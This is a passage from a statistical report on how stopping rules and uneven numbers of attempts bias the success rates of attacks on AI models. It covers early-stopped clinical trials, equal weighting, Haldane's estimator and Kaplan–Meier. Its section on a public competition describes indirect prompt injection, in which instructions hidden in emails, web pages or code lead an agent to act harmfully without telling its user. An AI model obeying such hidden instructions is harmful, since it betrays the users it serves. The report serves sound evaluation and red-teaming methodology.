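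Shin and colleagues extend the result to a wider class of rules, which they call optimistic. Under an optimistic rule, changing one failure to a success while leaving all other outcomes alone can make the testing end sooner but never later. The final success rate is then never too low on average. Adding a cap to such a rule leaves it optimistic, so a cap can shrink the bias but can't reverse it. (Rules that steer attempts towards the units with the best results so far have a different effect, which a later section covers.)

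Some stopping rules make good models look better and weak models look worse, which exaggerates the differences between them. The UK AI Security Institute's suggestion to end the repeats once a model's results are consistent is an example. Consider a simple version in which testers make two attempts and add two more only if the first two disagree. With p = 0.9, both attempts succeed in 81% of tests, for a rate of 100%, and both fail in 1%, for a rate of zero. In the other 18%, the testers make four attempts, with an average rate of 70%. The overall average is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 93.6%. With p = 0.1 it is 6.4%, and with p = 0.5 it is exactly 50%.

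### Clinical trials that stopped early

Medical researchers have debated the same problem for decades, because they often end a trial when the interim results look very good. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared the results of 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with those of 424 trials that addressed the same 63 medical questions but had not. For each trial they calculated the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it.

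On average, the relative risk in the early-stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the matching trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the matching trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the early-stopped ones would typically show about 43%. The gap was largest in trials that recorded few events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500 and 0.88 for those with more. Once Bassler and colleagues took the number of events into account, the gap was no smaller in trials with a formal stopping rule.

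Several statisticians objected that this comparison does not measure bias. In one of the letters published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor pointed out that a trial's own results determine which of the two groups it belongs to. They compared this to running a trial and then assigning the patients who did well to the treatment group. In the capped example with p = 0.1, tests that stop before the tenth attempt have an average success rate of 37.8%, while tests that reach it average 1%, a 38-fold difference even though the units are identical.

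The objection is right about the ratio of 0.71, because part of that gap comes from results in the other group that are too low. Bassler and colleagues also compared the early-stopped trials with all trials on the same question, including the early-stopped ones, and found a ratio of 0.85. That comparison still shows that a reader who sees only a trial that stopped early should expect its estimate to be too high, but it doesn't show that the average of all the trials is too high.

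*On the (ir)relevance of stopping rules in meta-analysis* (Senn, 2012) illustrates this second point with an example of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. The true treatment effect is 1, and researchers check each trial halfway through and stop it if the result is statistically significant. About 17 of every 100 trials stop early, with an average estimate of 3.09, and the other 83 finish with an average of 0.78. Counting every trial equally gives an average of 1.17, which is too high. Counting the completed trials twice as much, because they have twice as many patients, gives an average of 1.

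Weighting by size works for the same reason as pooling tests with equal p. The first halves of the 83 completed trials average only 0.56, because the trials with better first halves stopped early. Including the 17 stopped trials brings the first-half average to 1. The second halves also average 1, because nobody used their results to decide whether to stop. Weighting by size gives each half-trial the same influence, so the overall average is also 1.

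Leaving out the early-stopped trials biases the combined estimate. In *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping*, Schou and Marschner (2013) found in simulations that meta-analyses of all trials were essentially unbiased, while excluding the early-stopped ones could make treatments look substantially less effective than they were. In the capped example, excluding the tests that stopped before the tenth attempt would give an estimate of 1% for a true rate of 10%. Law, Robertson and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure* that GRADE, an influential set of guidelines for judging medical evidence, nevertheless recommends that reviewers repeat their analysis without the early-stopped trials and trust that result more if the two differ.

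The balance also depends on the other trials existing and being available. In their reply to the letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori argued that early-stopped trials carry more weight in real meta-analyses than theory predicts, because journals may be slower to publish less impressive results and an apparent success may discourage researchers from starting further trials. *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* accepts that the overestimate is trivial in theory when trials follow appropriate stopping rules, but lists similar circumstances in which early-stopped trials contribute too much. AI evaluators who publish only the attacks that worked also leave out results needed for the balance. In the capped example, pooling only the tests that ended in a success gives a success rate of 21.5% instead of 10%.

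Meta-analysts usually weight a trial by its estimated precision, not directly by its size. The estimated precision depends on the observed rate, so results that happen to be extreme receive too much weight. Law and colleagues found that this can cause bias when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. With a true rate of 30% and 233 patients per trial, the bias was only about 0.2 percentage points. The problem can be much worse in a test that ends at the first success. If the first attack on a model succeeds, the observed success rate is 100%, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and the weight is infinite. Weighting by the number of attempts avoids this.

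The medical result applies fully only to repeated tests of units with the same p. Senn's trials all estimate one treatment effect, and Law and colleagues also assume a common effect, but AI models and tasks often differ greatly in p. Suppose evaluators make 50 attempts on each of two models, one with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.1. For each model, they stop if at least 15 attempts succeed and otherwise make 50 more. They will almost always stop after 50 attempts on the first model and make 100 on the second. Each model's observed success rate is then almost unbiased, but the pooled rate is about 35/150, or 23.3%, whereas the mean of the true rates is 30%.

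## When does giving every model equal weight help, and when does it make things worse?

In the last example, pooling gave 23.3% instead of the true 30%. Equal weighting would have given almost exactly 30%, because each model's own rate was nearly unbiased. But if the testers had stopped each test at the first success, equal weighting would have given 47.5%. Biostatisticians have worked out when equal weighting is valid, mostly for medical data in which the size of a group is related to the health of its members.

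### Patients with few teeth

*Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives the example of a dental study in which patients with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition. Each patient is a cluster (a unit, in this report), and the teeth are its members. The cluster size is informative if the average condition of a tooth picked at random from each patient depends on how many teeth the patient has.

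Suppose three patients have 28, 20 and 4 teeth, of which 2, 4 and 3 are decayed. Of all 52 teeth, 9 are decayed, or 17.3%. The patients' own rates are 7.1%, 20% and 75%, which average 34.0%. Both figures are correct. A tooth picked at random from all 52 has a 17.3% chance of being decayed, but the chance is 34.0% if we first pick a patient at random and then one of that patient's teeth. Statisticians call the first an inference about all members and the second an inference about a typical member of a typical cluster. Someone ordering filling material needs the 17.3%, while someone who wants to know how patients are doing needs the 34.0%.

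The pooled rate often has no such use in an AI evaluation, because testers usually decide how many attempts to make on each model, whereas a patient's number of teeth is a fact about the patient. The pooled rate is useful if N is set outside the evaluation, for example if N is the number of requests that customers sent to each model last month. The pooled rate is then the share of all those requests that went wrong. If testers chose N, the pooled rate mostly reflects how they spent their time, and the mean of p over the models is usually the better estimand.

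### Drawing one attempt per model

In 2001, Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg proposed a way to estimate the rate for a typical member of a typical cluster. Their method, within-cluster resampling, has four steps:

1. Draw one member at random from each cluster.
2. Calculate the estimate from these members alone. They come from different clusters, so ordinary methods for independent data apply.
3. Return to the full data and repeat the draw many times.
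4. Average the estimates.

With the three patients, each draw takes one tooth from each patient. The first patient's tooth has a 2 in 28 chance of being decayed, the second's has a 4 in 20 chance and the third's has a 3 in 4 chance. The average over many draws therefore approaches (2/28 + 4/20 + 3/4)/3, the same 34.0% as before. For a simple success rate, this method is a slow way to calculate the equal-weight average. It is more useful for regressions, such as estimating how much a particular jailbreak raises the odds of success across models that received different numbers of attempts.

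Williamson, Datta and Satten showed in 2003 that the draws are unnecessary. Their approach uses an estimating equation, which defines an estimate as the value that makes a sum of deviations equal to zero. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt j on unit i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The pooled rate is the value of μ that solves

Σᵢ Σⱼ (Yᵢⱼ − μ) = 0.

Williamson and colleagues divide each unit's part of the sum by its size:

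Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ (Yᵢⱼ − μ) = 0.

The inner sum is Sᵢ − Nᵢμ. Dividing it by Nᵢ gives Sᵢ/Nᵢ − μ for unit i, so the solution is the equal-weight average. Each tooth has a weight of 1/28 for the patient with 28 teeth and 1/4 for the patient with 4, so each patient's weights add up to 1.

Resampling and weighting are closely related because each member of unit i has a 1/Nᵢ chance of being drawn, so averaging the estimating equations over all possible draws gives the weighted equation. Weighting solves this average equation, while resampling solves a separate equation for each draw and then averages the solutions. For a simple success rate the results are identical. In a logistic regression (the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes) they differ slightly, because the solution is not a linear function of the data, but the difference disappears as the number of units grows. *Review of methods for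 handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) describes the methods as equivalent in large samples, with resampling needing more computation. A large sample here means many units, so three models are a small sample even with a million attempts on each.

### The same models under two testing rules

Suppose half the models have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.1, so the true mean is 30%. One team decides in advance to make 10 attempts on each weaker model (p = 0.5) and 100 on each more resistant one (p = 0.1). Another team tests every model until its first success. The table shows what the two averages approach as the number of models grows.

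| Testing rule | Attempts at p = 0.5 | Attempts at p = 0.1 | Pooled rate | Equal-weight average | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 10 | 100 | 13.6% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Stop at first success | 2 on average | 10 on average | 16.7% | 47.5% | 30.0% |

For every two models, one of each kind, the first team expects 5 + 10 = 15 successes in 110 attempts, a pooled rate of 13.6%. The models' own rates average 50% and 10%, so equal weighting gives the correct mean of 30% and removes an error of 16 percentage points. The second team gets 2 successes in an average of 12 attempts, a pooled rate of 16.7%, which is 13 points too low. By the first-success formula, the models' own rates average 69.3% and 25.6%, so equal weighting gives 47.5%, which is 17 points too high.

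Dividing by N corrects how much influence each model has but doesn't change the model's own rate. It gives the right answer only if that rate is already correct on average for a test of any given size. The first team meets this condition, since ten attempts on a model with p = 0.5 give 50% on average. The second team doesn't, because a test that ended after one attempt always has a rate of 100% and one that ended after seven always has a rate of 1/7, whichever kind of model was tested.

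Resampling fails in the same way. If we draw one recorded attempt from each of the second team's weaker models, 69.3% of the draws will be successes, not 50%, because every record contains a success and half of the records contain only a success.

Seaman and colleagues make a distinction that explains why the dental theory does not carry over. Weighting by 1/N always describes a typical observed member. That may be enough for teeth, because a lost tooth has no current condition to measure. But p also describes the attempts that the testers didn't make. One set of sufficient conditions for the weighted estimate to cover missing members too includes the requirement that, given the number of members observed, every set of that size was equally likely to be the observed one.

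Stopping at the first success breaks this requirement. Suppose that in ten attempts, a model would succeed only on attempts 3 and 8. Testers who stop at the first success always record attempts 1 to 3, which gives a rate of 33%. If they recorded three of the ten attempts at random instead, the rate would on average be the correct 20%.

Equal weighting can work well even without a fixed N, provided every test is long enough to contain many successes. If the second team waited for ten successes on each model, equal weighting would give about 32%, because the models' own rates would be nearly unbiased. The pooled rate would still tend to 16.7%, since the resistant models would still take five times as many attempts. A low cap on attempts doesn't have the same effect. If testing stops at the first success or after 10 attempts, equal weighting gives 46.4%.

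### The cost in precision

Equal weighting gives a model with two attempts as much influence as a model with 100, and two attempts say little about p. If the testers fixed the numbers of attempts in advance and care only about the m models on their list, the variance of the equal-weight average is

[p₁(1 − p₁)/N₁ + … + pₘ(1 − pₘ)/Nₘ] / m².

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose ten models all have p = 0.3, and nine receive 100 attempts but the tenth receives two. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if all ten had received 100. The tenth model accounts for 85% of the variance. Eight more attempts on it would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points, while eight more on any other model would make almost no difference.

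When all units have the same p, pooling is correct and more precise than weighting each attempt by 1/N, which gives every unit equal weight. Seaman and colleagues give a formula for the loss of precision, taken from Benhin, Rao and Scott (2005). The efficiency of equal weighting relative to pooling is 1 divided by the product of the average of N and the average of 1/N. If half the units have one attempt and half have four, this is 1/(2.5 × 0.625), or 0.64, so equal weighting needs 100 units to match the precision of pooling with 64. If half have 10 attempts and half have 100, the efficiency falls to 0.33.

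But when the models differ, pooling's extra precision helps little. Suppose the first team in the table tests ten models of each kind. Its equal-weight average is centered on the true mean of 30%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The pooled rate has a standard error of only 1.0 point, but it is centered on 13.6%, so a confidence interval based on it would almost never contain the true mean.

The variance has another part if the models stand for a wider population of models. With σ² for the variance of p in that population, it becomes

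σ²/m + (average of p(1 − p)/N) / m.

*Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* splits the variance of a cluster's result similarly, but on the log-odds scale. More attempts shrink only the second term. In the two-group example σ is 0.2, so with 20 models the first term alone gives a standard error of 4.5 points. The loss from equal weighting matters less in such cases, because most of the uncertainty comes from which models the testers happened to include.

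To get an interval, evaluators can divide the sample variance of the models' rates by m. The result estimates both terms together and is too large, on average, if only the listed models matter. Plugging each observed rate into the formula for a fixed list is riskier, because the estimated variance for a model with a single attempt is always zero. For regressions with 1/N weights, *Estimating Marginal Odds Ratios for Cluster Randomized Trials* recommends standard errors that allow for clustering, usually with a correction for a small number of clusters, but notes that nobody seems to have studied whether these standard errors are unbiased with the weights.

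Some common methods give larger units more weight, but not in full proportion to N. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same unit, and size is not informative, the estimate is most precise when each unit's rate is weighted in proportion to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). This is pooling when ρ = 0 and equal weighting when ρ = 1. In the two-group example with 10 and 100 attempts, ρ is 0.19 and the weighted rate is 26.9%, which is neither the pooled rate nor the mean over models.

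Medical statisticians have found the same problem in trials that assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. Blette, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*, report that standard methods with this kind of weighting give biased estimates of both the average effect per person and the average effect per cluster when size is informative. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013), in *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference*, found that a modified version of within-cluster resampling, which uses the correlation to gain precision, can also be biased. (Hierarchical models, which a later section covers, are another alternative.)

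### Can a test show whether size is informative?

If size is not informative, the pooled rate and the equal-weight average estimate the same number. Benhin and colleagues built a test on this. It calculates both and checks whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. Blette and colleagues show that the corresponding gap in a cluster trial depends on the covariance between cluster size and treatment effect. The same algebra works for success rates:

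pooled rate − equal-weight average = Cov(N, S/N) / (mean of N).

If one model succeeds on 50% of 10 attempts and another on 10% of 100 attempts, the average of attempts times success rate (N × S/N) is 7.5, and the product of the two averages is 55 × 0.3 = 16.5. The covariance between attempts and success rate is therefore 7.5 − 16.5 = −9. Dividing it by the average of 55 attempts gives −16.4 percentage points, which is the difference between the pooled rate of 13.6% and the equal-weight average of 30%.

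A simple version of the test needs no formula for the standard error. We keep each model's observed rate, shuffle the numbers of attempts among the models, and recalculate the covariance each time. If few shuffles give a covariance as far from zero as the real one, size is probably informative. The test is only approximate, because rates from short tests vary more. Suppose three models with 10 attempts have rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, and three with 100 attempts have rates of 8%, 10% and 12%. There are 20 ways to assign the two sizes to the six models, and two of them separate the high rates from the low ones completely. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, even though the sizes separate the rates completely in the real data. With only two sizes and three models at each, this test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, so a non-significant result is no reason to pool.

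Another option is to add N to a regression and test whether it predicts the outcome. Seaman and colleagues did this with 920,566 births in 69 Scottish hospitals, which had between 19 and 80,749 births each. The outcome was the death of a newborn after a preterm birth. After adjustment for social deprivation, the odds of death were about 0.7% higher for each additional thousand births at the hospital (p = 0.04). They considered this weak evidence of informative size, and allowing for it did not change their main conclusion about deprivation.

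Leaving N in the regression as a correction changes the question the regression answers. Seaman and colleagues discuss a trial in which a toxin kills some fetuses in pregnant mice. The surviving pups have more space and nutrition, so they grow heavier. Comparing exposed and unexposed litters of the same size would miss that effect. The same problem arises in AI evaluation if a new safety filter makes a model harder to break and testers respond by making more attempts. Comparing models at equal N then misses part of the filter's effect. If testers stop at the first success, it misses the whole effect, because two models that both broke at attempt 7 have the same observed success rate, 1/7, with or without the filter.

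Seaman and colleagues consider it acceptable to test for informative size and then choose a method, but they prefer to run both methods and see whether the conclusion changes. Neither procedure is safe when the number of attempts depends on the outcomes. If every model has p = 0.1 and testers stop at the first success, each observed rate is exactly 1/N, where N is the number of attempts. An evaluator who tests for informative size will find a strong relation between N and the rate and choose equal weighting, which gives 25.6%, although the pooled rate is correct. The test can show that N and the recorded rates are related, but evaluators have to look at the testing protocol to find out why.

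### A competition with 271,588 attacks

Public competitions to attack AI models produce very uneven numbers of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the company Gray Swan hosted with support from AI developers and government institutes. Participants hid instructions in emails, web pages or code that an AI agent would read, and tried to make the agent do something harmful without telling its user. They saw the models under random false names and could switch freely between models and scenarios.

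Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, with 8,648 successes. The paper's text gives the number of attempts for the models with the highest and lowest success rates. The approximate success counts in the table are calculated from the rates.

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19,600 | about 1,670 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12,000 | about 60 | 0.5% |
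| All 13 models | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

Pooling the attempts on only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of 5.5%, while weighting the two models equally gives 4.5%. The pooled rate is higher because the more vulnerable model received more attempts. If stopping at the first success were the only influence, that model would have received fewer attempts, so something else must also have affected how participants divided their time.

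Dziemian and colleagues calculated each model's rate by dividing the number of successful attacks on it by the number of all attempts. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and about 13% of these counted as successes. An attempt that nobody submitted counted as a failure even if the agent had done the harmful thing, so the rates also depend on how well participants recognised and reported successes.

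The paper charts the success rate of each of the 13 models, so an equal-weight average can be calculated from the published figures. It also charts each model's total successes, and dividing these by the rates gives the approximate number of attempts on each model. But weighting the models equally doesn't correct the rates themselves, because each rate pools attempts by many people on many scenarios, and the participants decided how many attempts each scenario received.

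The mix of scenarios can greatly affect a model's overall rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen, and 8.9% in those where it called software tools. If participants had made a larger share of their attempts in the screen scenarios, its overall rate would have been higher without any change in the model. Three other models could not process images, so participants could not test them on those scenarios, and GPT-5.1 was included only in the final wave.

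If participants move on after a success, the mix of attempts across scenarios can reverse a ranking. Suppose each attempt against model A succeeds with probability 0.5 in one scenario and 0.02 in another, while each attempt against model B succeeds with probability 0.1 in both. Their mean success rates are 26% and 10%, so A is more vulnerable. If participants attack each scenario until the first success, A's pooled rate tends to 2/52, or 3.8%, and B's to 2/20, or 10%. Weighting the scenarios equally restores the order but gives 38.6% for A and 25.6% for B, both too high.

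It is unclear how often participants in the 2026 competition moved on for this reason, but an earlier Gray Swan competition rewarded moving on. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, with over 62,000 successes. Gray Swan ranked the top participants by unique breaks, with speed as the tie-breaker, so breaking the same model again in the same scenario did not improve a participant's rank. The top five all had 924 unique breaks, presumably the number of combinations of model and scenario on offer.

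The 2025 success rates also use a different denominator. The organisers divided successes by user sessions and reported 12.7% overall, while dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. Most of the difference between the 12.7% and the 3.2% from 2026 could therefore come from the change of denominator rather than from agents becoming safer. The organisers also warned that OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its rate. Weighting by N can't correct for that if participants had already become better at attacking by then.

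Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven in 2026, but argue that the differences between models are real. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates. Each model's successes also grew roughly in proportion to its attempts throughout the competition. This last point is weaker evidence than it looks, because if participants keep dividing their attempts between easy and hard scenarios in the same way, the pooled rate will be stable even if it differs from the mean over scenarios.

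A follow-up provides better evidence because it tested the models on a common set of 2,679 successful attacks (slightly fewer for models without image support). Claude Opus 4.5 still had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 45%, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier were now higher, at 53% and 51%. These percentages are also affected by selection, because the set contained more attacks that had originally worked on vulnerable models. Even so, uneven effort is very unlikely to explain the large gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order among the more vulnerable models is much less certain.

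The published confidence intervals do not reflect this uncertainty. For scenarios with software tools, the paper gives a success rate of 4.82% (95% interval 4.68% to 4.96%). An interval that narrow would require about 90,000 independent attempts. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and participants often reused an attack that had worked. One template produced 63 of the successful attacks in the follow-up set, across 21 scenarios and nine models. With different participants, the rate could easily have fallen outside the interval.

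To correct the rates properly, evaluators would need a log of who made each attempt, on which model and scenario, and in what order. They could then weight scenarios equally and check whether participants stopped after a success. The organisers gave the full dataset only to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI companies received the data on their own models and on open-weight ones, which is enough for a company to correct its own models' rates but not to compare them with those of competitors' closed models.

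## Can success rates be recovered from tests that have already stopped early?

If each test stopped at its first success, the equal-weight average is too high, and the pooled rate is too low whenever p differs between models. Some estimators avoid both errors without assuming anything about how p varies, but they can be imprecise because they use only part of the record. Methods that use more of the record, or predict beyond the cap, need further assumptions.

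### The first attempt

Testers who stop at the first success always make a first attempt, which succeeds with probability p. We can therefore score each unit 1 if its first attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and average the scores. For the three models with p = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, this average tends to the correct 20.3%. Drawing a random attempt from each record, as within-cluster resampling does, gives 33.2%.

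No other calculation from a single unit's record is unbiased for every p. To see why, let f(n) be the estimate we report when the first success comes at attempt n. It is right on average if

f(1)p + f(2)p(1 − p) + f(3)p(1 − p)² + … = p.

Dividing by p gives

f(1) + f(2)(1 − p) + f(3)(1 − p)² + … = 1.

This must hold for every p between 0 and 1. A power series can equal 1 on an interval only if its first coefficient is 1 and all the others are 0, so f(1) = 1 and f(n) = 0 for every later attempt. With a cap, comparing coefficients in the same way gives 0 for a unit that reaches the cap unbroken. A more general theorem in *On the construction of unbiased estimators for the group testing problem* (Haber and Malinovsky, 2018) leads to the same estimator.

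A model that broke on the second attempt and one that withstood 1,000 attempts both score 0. This ignores the difference between them, but any partial credit for breaking on the second attempt would make the estimate wrong on average for some values of p.

The same argument applies to success within k attempts. The only unbiased estimate from one unit is 1 if it succeeded by attempt k and 0 if it didn't. Averaging these estimates over units gives the simple share recommended earlier for pass@k.

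Aider's first-try rates are estimates of this kind. GPT-5's rate of 52.0% has a standard error of at most 3.3 percentage points. The estimate is valid even though models saw error messages before their second tries, because it uses only first tries.

### Waiting for more than one success

If testers wait for a fixed number of successes r, with r at least 2, they can use much more of the record. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that

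(r − 1)/(N − 1)

is then an unbiased estimate of p. The rule came from blood tests. According to *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), Haldane described a way of using a haemacytometer, a device for counting blood cells, in which the observer stops after recording a fixed number of cells.

Suppose a test stops at its third success, which comes on attempt 21. The usual rate is 3/21, or 14.3%. Haldane's estimate is 2/20, or 10%, because it leaves out the last attempt, which had to be a success under the stopping rule.

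We can check the formula for p = 0.5 and r = 2. The second success comes at attempt 2 with probability 1/4, at attempt 3 with probability 1/4 and at attempt 4 with probability 3/16. The formula's estimates in these cases are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Multiplying each estimate by its probability gives 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Each later term is half the one before, so the terms sum to 1/2, which equals p. The usual rate, 2/N, averages 0.614.

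The estimate is unbiased for each unit, so averaging the estimates with equal weight gives an unbiased estimate of the mean p, however much the units differ. If the number of attempts is also capped, the estimate for a unit that reaches the cap with fewer than r successes is the ordinary rate S/N.

The correction matters less as r grows. If the tenth success comes at attempt 100, the estimate is 9/99, or 9.1%, instead of 10%. Haldane's approximate variance, r(N − r)/[N²(N − 1)], gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, more than three times the size of the correction.

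Waiting for r successes also gives roughly the same relative error for any small p. The standard error is about p/√r, so 100 successes give an error of about 10% of p whether p is 0.1 or 0.0001. A fixed number of attempts can't guarantee this, because a small enough p will usually produce no successes. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) uses sampling that stops after a set number of successes for the same reason.

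### Counting the possible orders

In 1946, Girshick, Mosteller and Savage published a method that covers a much wider class of stopping rules than those that simply count successes. *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation* (Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha, 2020) reviews it. The method uses the final numbers of successes and failures to list every order in which they could have occurred under the stopping rule. The estimated success rate is the share of these orders that begin with a success.

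This works because each order with s successes and f failures has probability pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, so all orders with the same totals are equally likely. The share that begin with a success is therefore the chance that the first attempt succeeded, given the totals. Averaged over all possible totals, this chance equals p. Replacing an unbiased estimate with its average given the totals is called the Rao–Blackwell method, and *An improved estimator of the mean for a sequential binomial sampling plan* derives an estimator this way. Haldane's formula is a special case. When testing stops at the r-th success, on attempt N, the other r − 1 successes can be anywhere in the first N − 1 attempts, so the first attempt succeeded with probability (r − 1)/(N − 1).

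This example uses the rule from an earlier section, in which testers make two attempts and add two more only if the first two disagree. In the table, 1 means success and 0 means failure.

| Final result | Allowed orders | Orders that begin with a success | Estimate | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 11 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 of 2 | 00 | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 4 | 1011, 0111 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 75% |
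| 2 of 4 | 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 of 4 | 1000, 0100 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 25% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.9, the estimate averages 0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 90%, while the usual rate averages 93.6%. The estimate always equals the success rate in the first two attempts, so the extra attempts don't affect it.

Tarafdar and colleagues work through a rule that ends at 3 heads or 5 tails in a series of coin tosses. If the third head comes at the sixth toss, the first five tosses contain 2 heads in any order. There are 10 such orders, and 4 of them begin with a head, so the estimate is 2/5. If the fifth tail comes at the sixth toss instead, the single head can be at any of the first five tosses, and the estimate is 1/5. (Their table has 3/5 for the first case, and 1 for a third head at the seventh toss. Those two entries are mistakes, since the correct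 counts give 2/5 and 1/3.)

The method can give odd answers when the rule depends on more than the running totals. An earlier example had 10 pilot attempts, followed by 10 more if any succeeded and 90 more if none did. Suppose all 10 pilot attempts fail and three of the next 90 succeed. Every order that leads to 100 attempts begins with 10 failures, so the estimate is 0%. Using only the new attempts is also unbiased and gives 3/90, or 3.3%, which is clearly more sensible for this record.

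### The price in precision

The first attempt alone gives a very imprecise estimate of a single model's success rate. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated tests, in percentage points. The last column is for a fixed number of attempts equal to the average number needed to reach two successes (2/p).

| True p | First attempt | Haldane's estimate, r = 2 | Usual rate, 2/p attempts fixed in advance |
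|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 31.1 | 25.0 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Waiting for a second success doubles the average number of attempts, but for p = 0.01 it reduces the standard deviation of the estimate to about a fifth. Testers who must stop early can gain a lot by stopping at the second success instead of the first. A low cap on attempts reduces this gain because many units never reach two successes.

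Averaging over many units also reduces random error. With 100 models at p = 0.1, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points for the mean of the first attempts and 1.2 for the mean of Haldane's estimates.

The first attempt alone can be a more accurate estimate of a model's success rate than the usual rate, S/N, from the same test. For a single model with p = 0.1 tested until its first success, the root-mean-square error is 30 percentage points for the first attempt and 32 for S/N. At p = 0.5, S/N is more accurate, with an error of 37 points compared with 50 for the first attempt. When results are averaged over enough models, the first attempt is more accurate at any p, because averaging reduces random error but not the bias in S/N.

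Mistakes by the judge need a separate correction. Suppose a judge flags 1% of harmless responses and 90% of harmful ones, and 20% of first attempts are flagged. The corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 21.3%. For a single unit, the formula gives −1.1% if the judge didn't flag the first attempt and 111% if it did. Haber and Malinovsky, who study medical tests on groups of specimens, prove that with an error-prone test every unbiased estimator sometimes falls outside the range from 0% to 100%, whatever the stopping rule. These impossible values don't bias the average as long as evaluators include them without rounding them to 0% or 100%.

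### Units with different caps

The share of units that succeeded within k attempts can't be calculated directly if testers gave up on some units before attempt k. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study before it ends. They call such records censored, and the standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

Here the number of attempts takes the place of time. At each attempt, we divide the number of successes by the number of units still in testing. Subtracting this ratio from one gives the share of those units that stay unbroken at that attempt. Multiplying the shares for attempts 1 through k gives the proportion still unbroken after k attempts.

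Suppose five of ten units had their first success at attempts 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7, and testers stopped on the other five after 3, 3, 5, 10 and 10 failed attempts.

| Attempt | Units in testing | Successes | Share that stay unbroken | Unbroken so far | Units that then leave unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7/7 | 70.0% | 2 |
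| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 56.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4/4 | 56.0% | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3/3 | 56.0% | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 37.3% | 0 |
| 8–10 | 2 | 0 | 2/2 | 37.3% | 2 |

The estimated rate of success within 5 attempts is 100% − 56% = 44%, and within 10 attempts it is 62.7%. For k = 1, the method gives 20%, the same as the first-attempt estimator. With only ten units, the standard error of the 44% estimate is about 17 percentage points.

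Two simpler calculations are biased. Counting the two units that left after attempt 3 as failures gives 4/10, or 40%, which ignores the chance that they would have broken at attempt 4 or 5. Leaving them out gives 4/8, or 50%, which is too high on average because a unit with a cap of 3 is counted if it breaks but left out if it resists all three attempts.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator needs no assumption about how p varies between units, but it does assume that unbroken units whose testing stops would be as likely to break on later attempts as unbroken units whose testing continues. This holds if testers set the caps at random, or if a shared computing budget ran out at an arbitrary point. It fails if testers give up sooner on units they consider robust.

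Suppose half the units are weak (p = 0.5) and half are robust (p = 0.05), and the testers correctly guess which are which. They allow up to 10 attempts on each weak unit but only 2 on each robust one. After attempt 2, only weak units are still being tested, and the estimator treats the robust units that were dropped as if they were equally weak. With many units, the estimated rate of success within 5 attempts approaches 92.8%, but the true value is 59.7%. If the testers instead allow 2 attempts on the weak units and 10 on the robust ones, the estimate approaches 50.6%.

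An evaluator can't detect this error from the sequence of outcomes, because the missing attempts never happened. If testers recorded which units they considered robust, the evaluator can run the calculation separately for each group and combine the results, weighted by group size. But this works only up to the smaller cap. In the example, nobody made a third attempt on a robust unit, so those units' success rate within 5 attempts can't be estimated without a further assumption.

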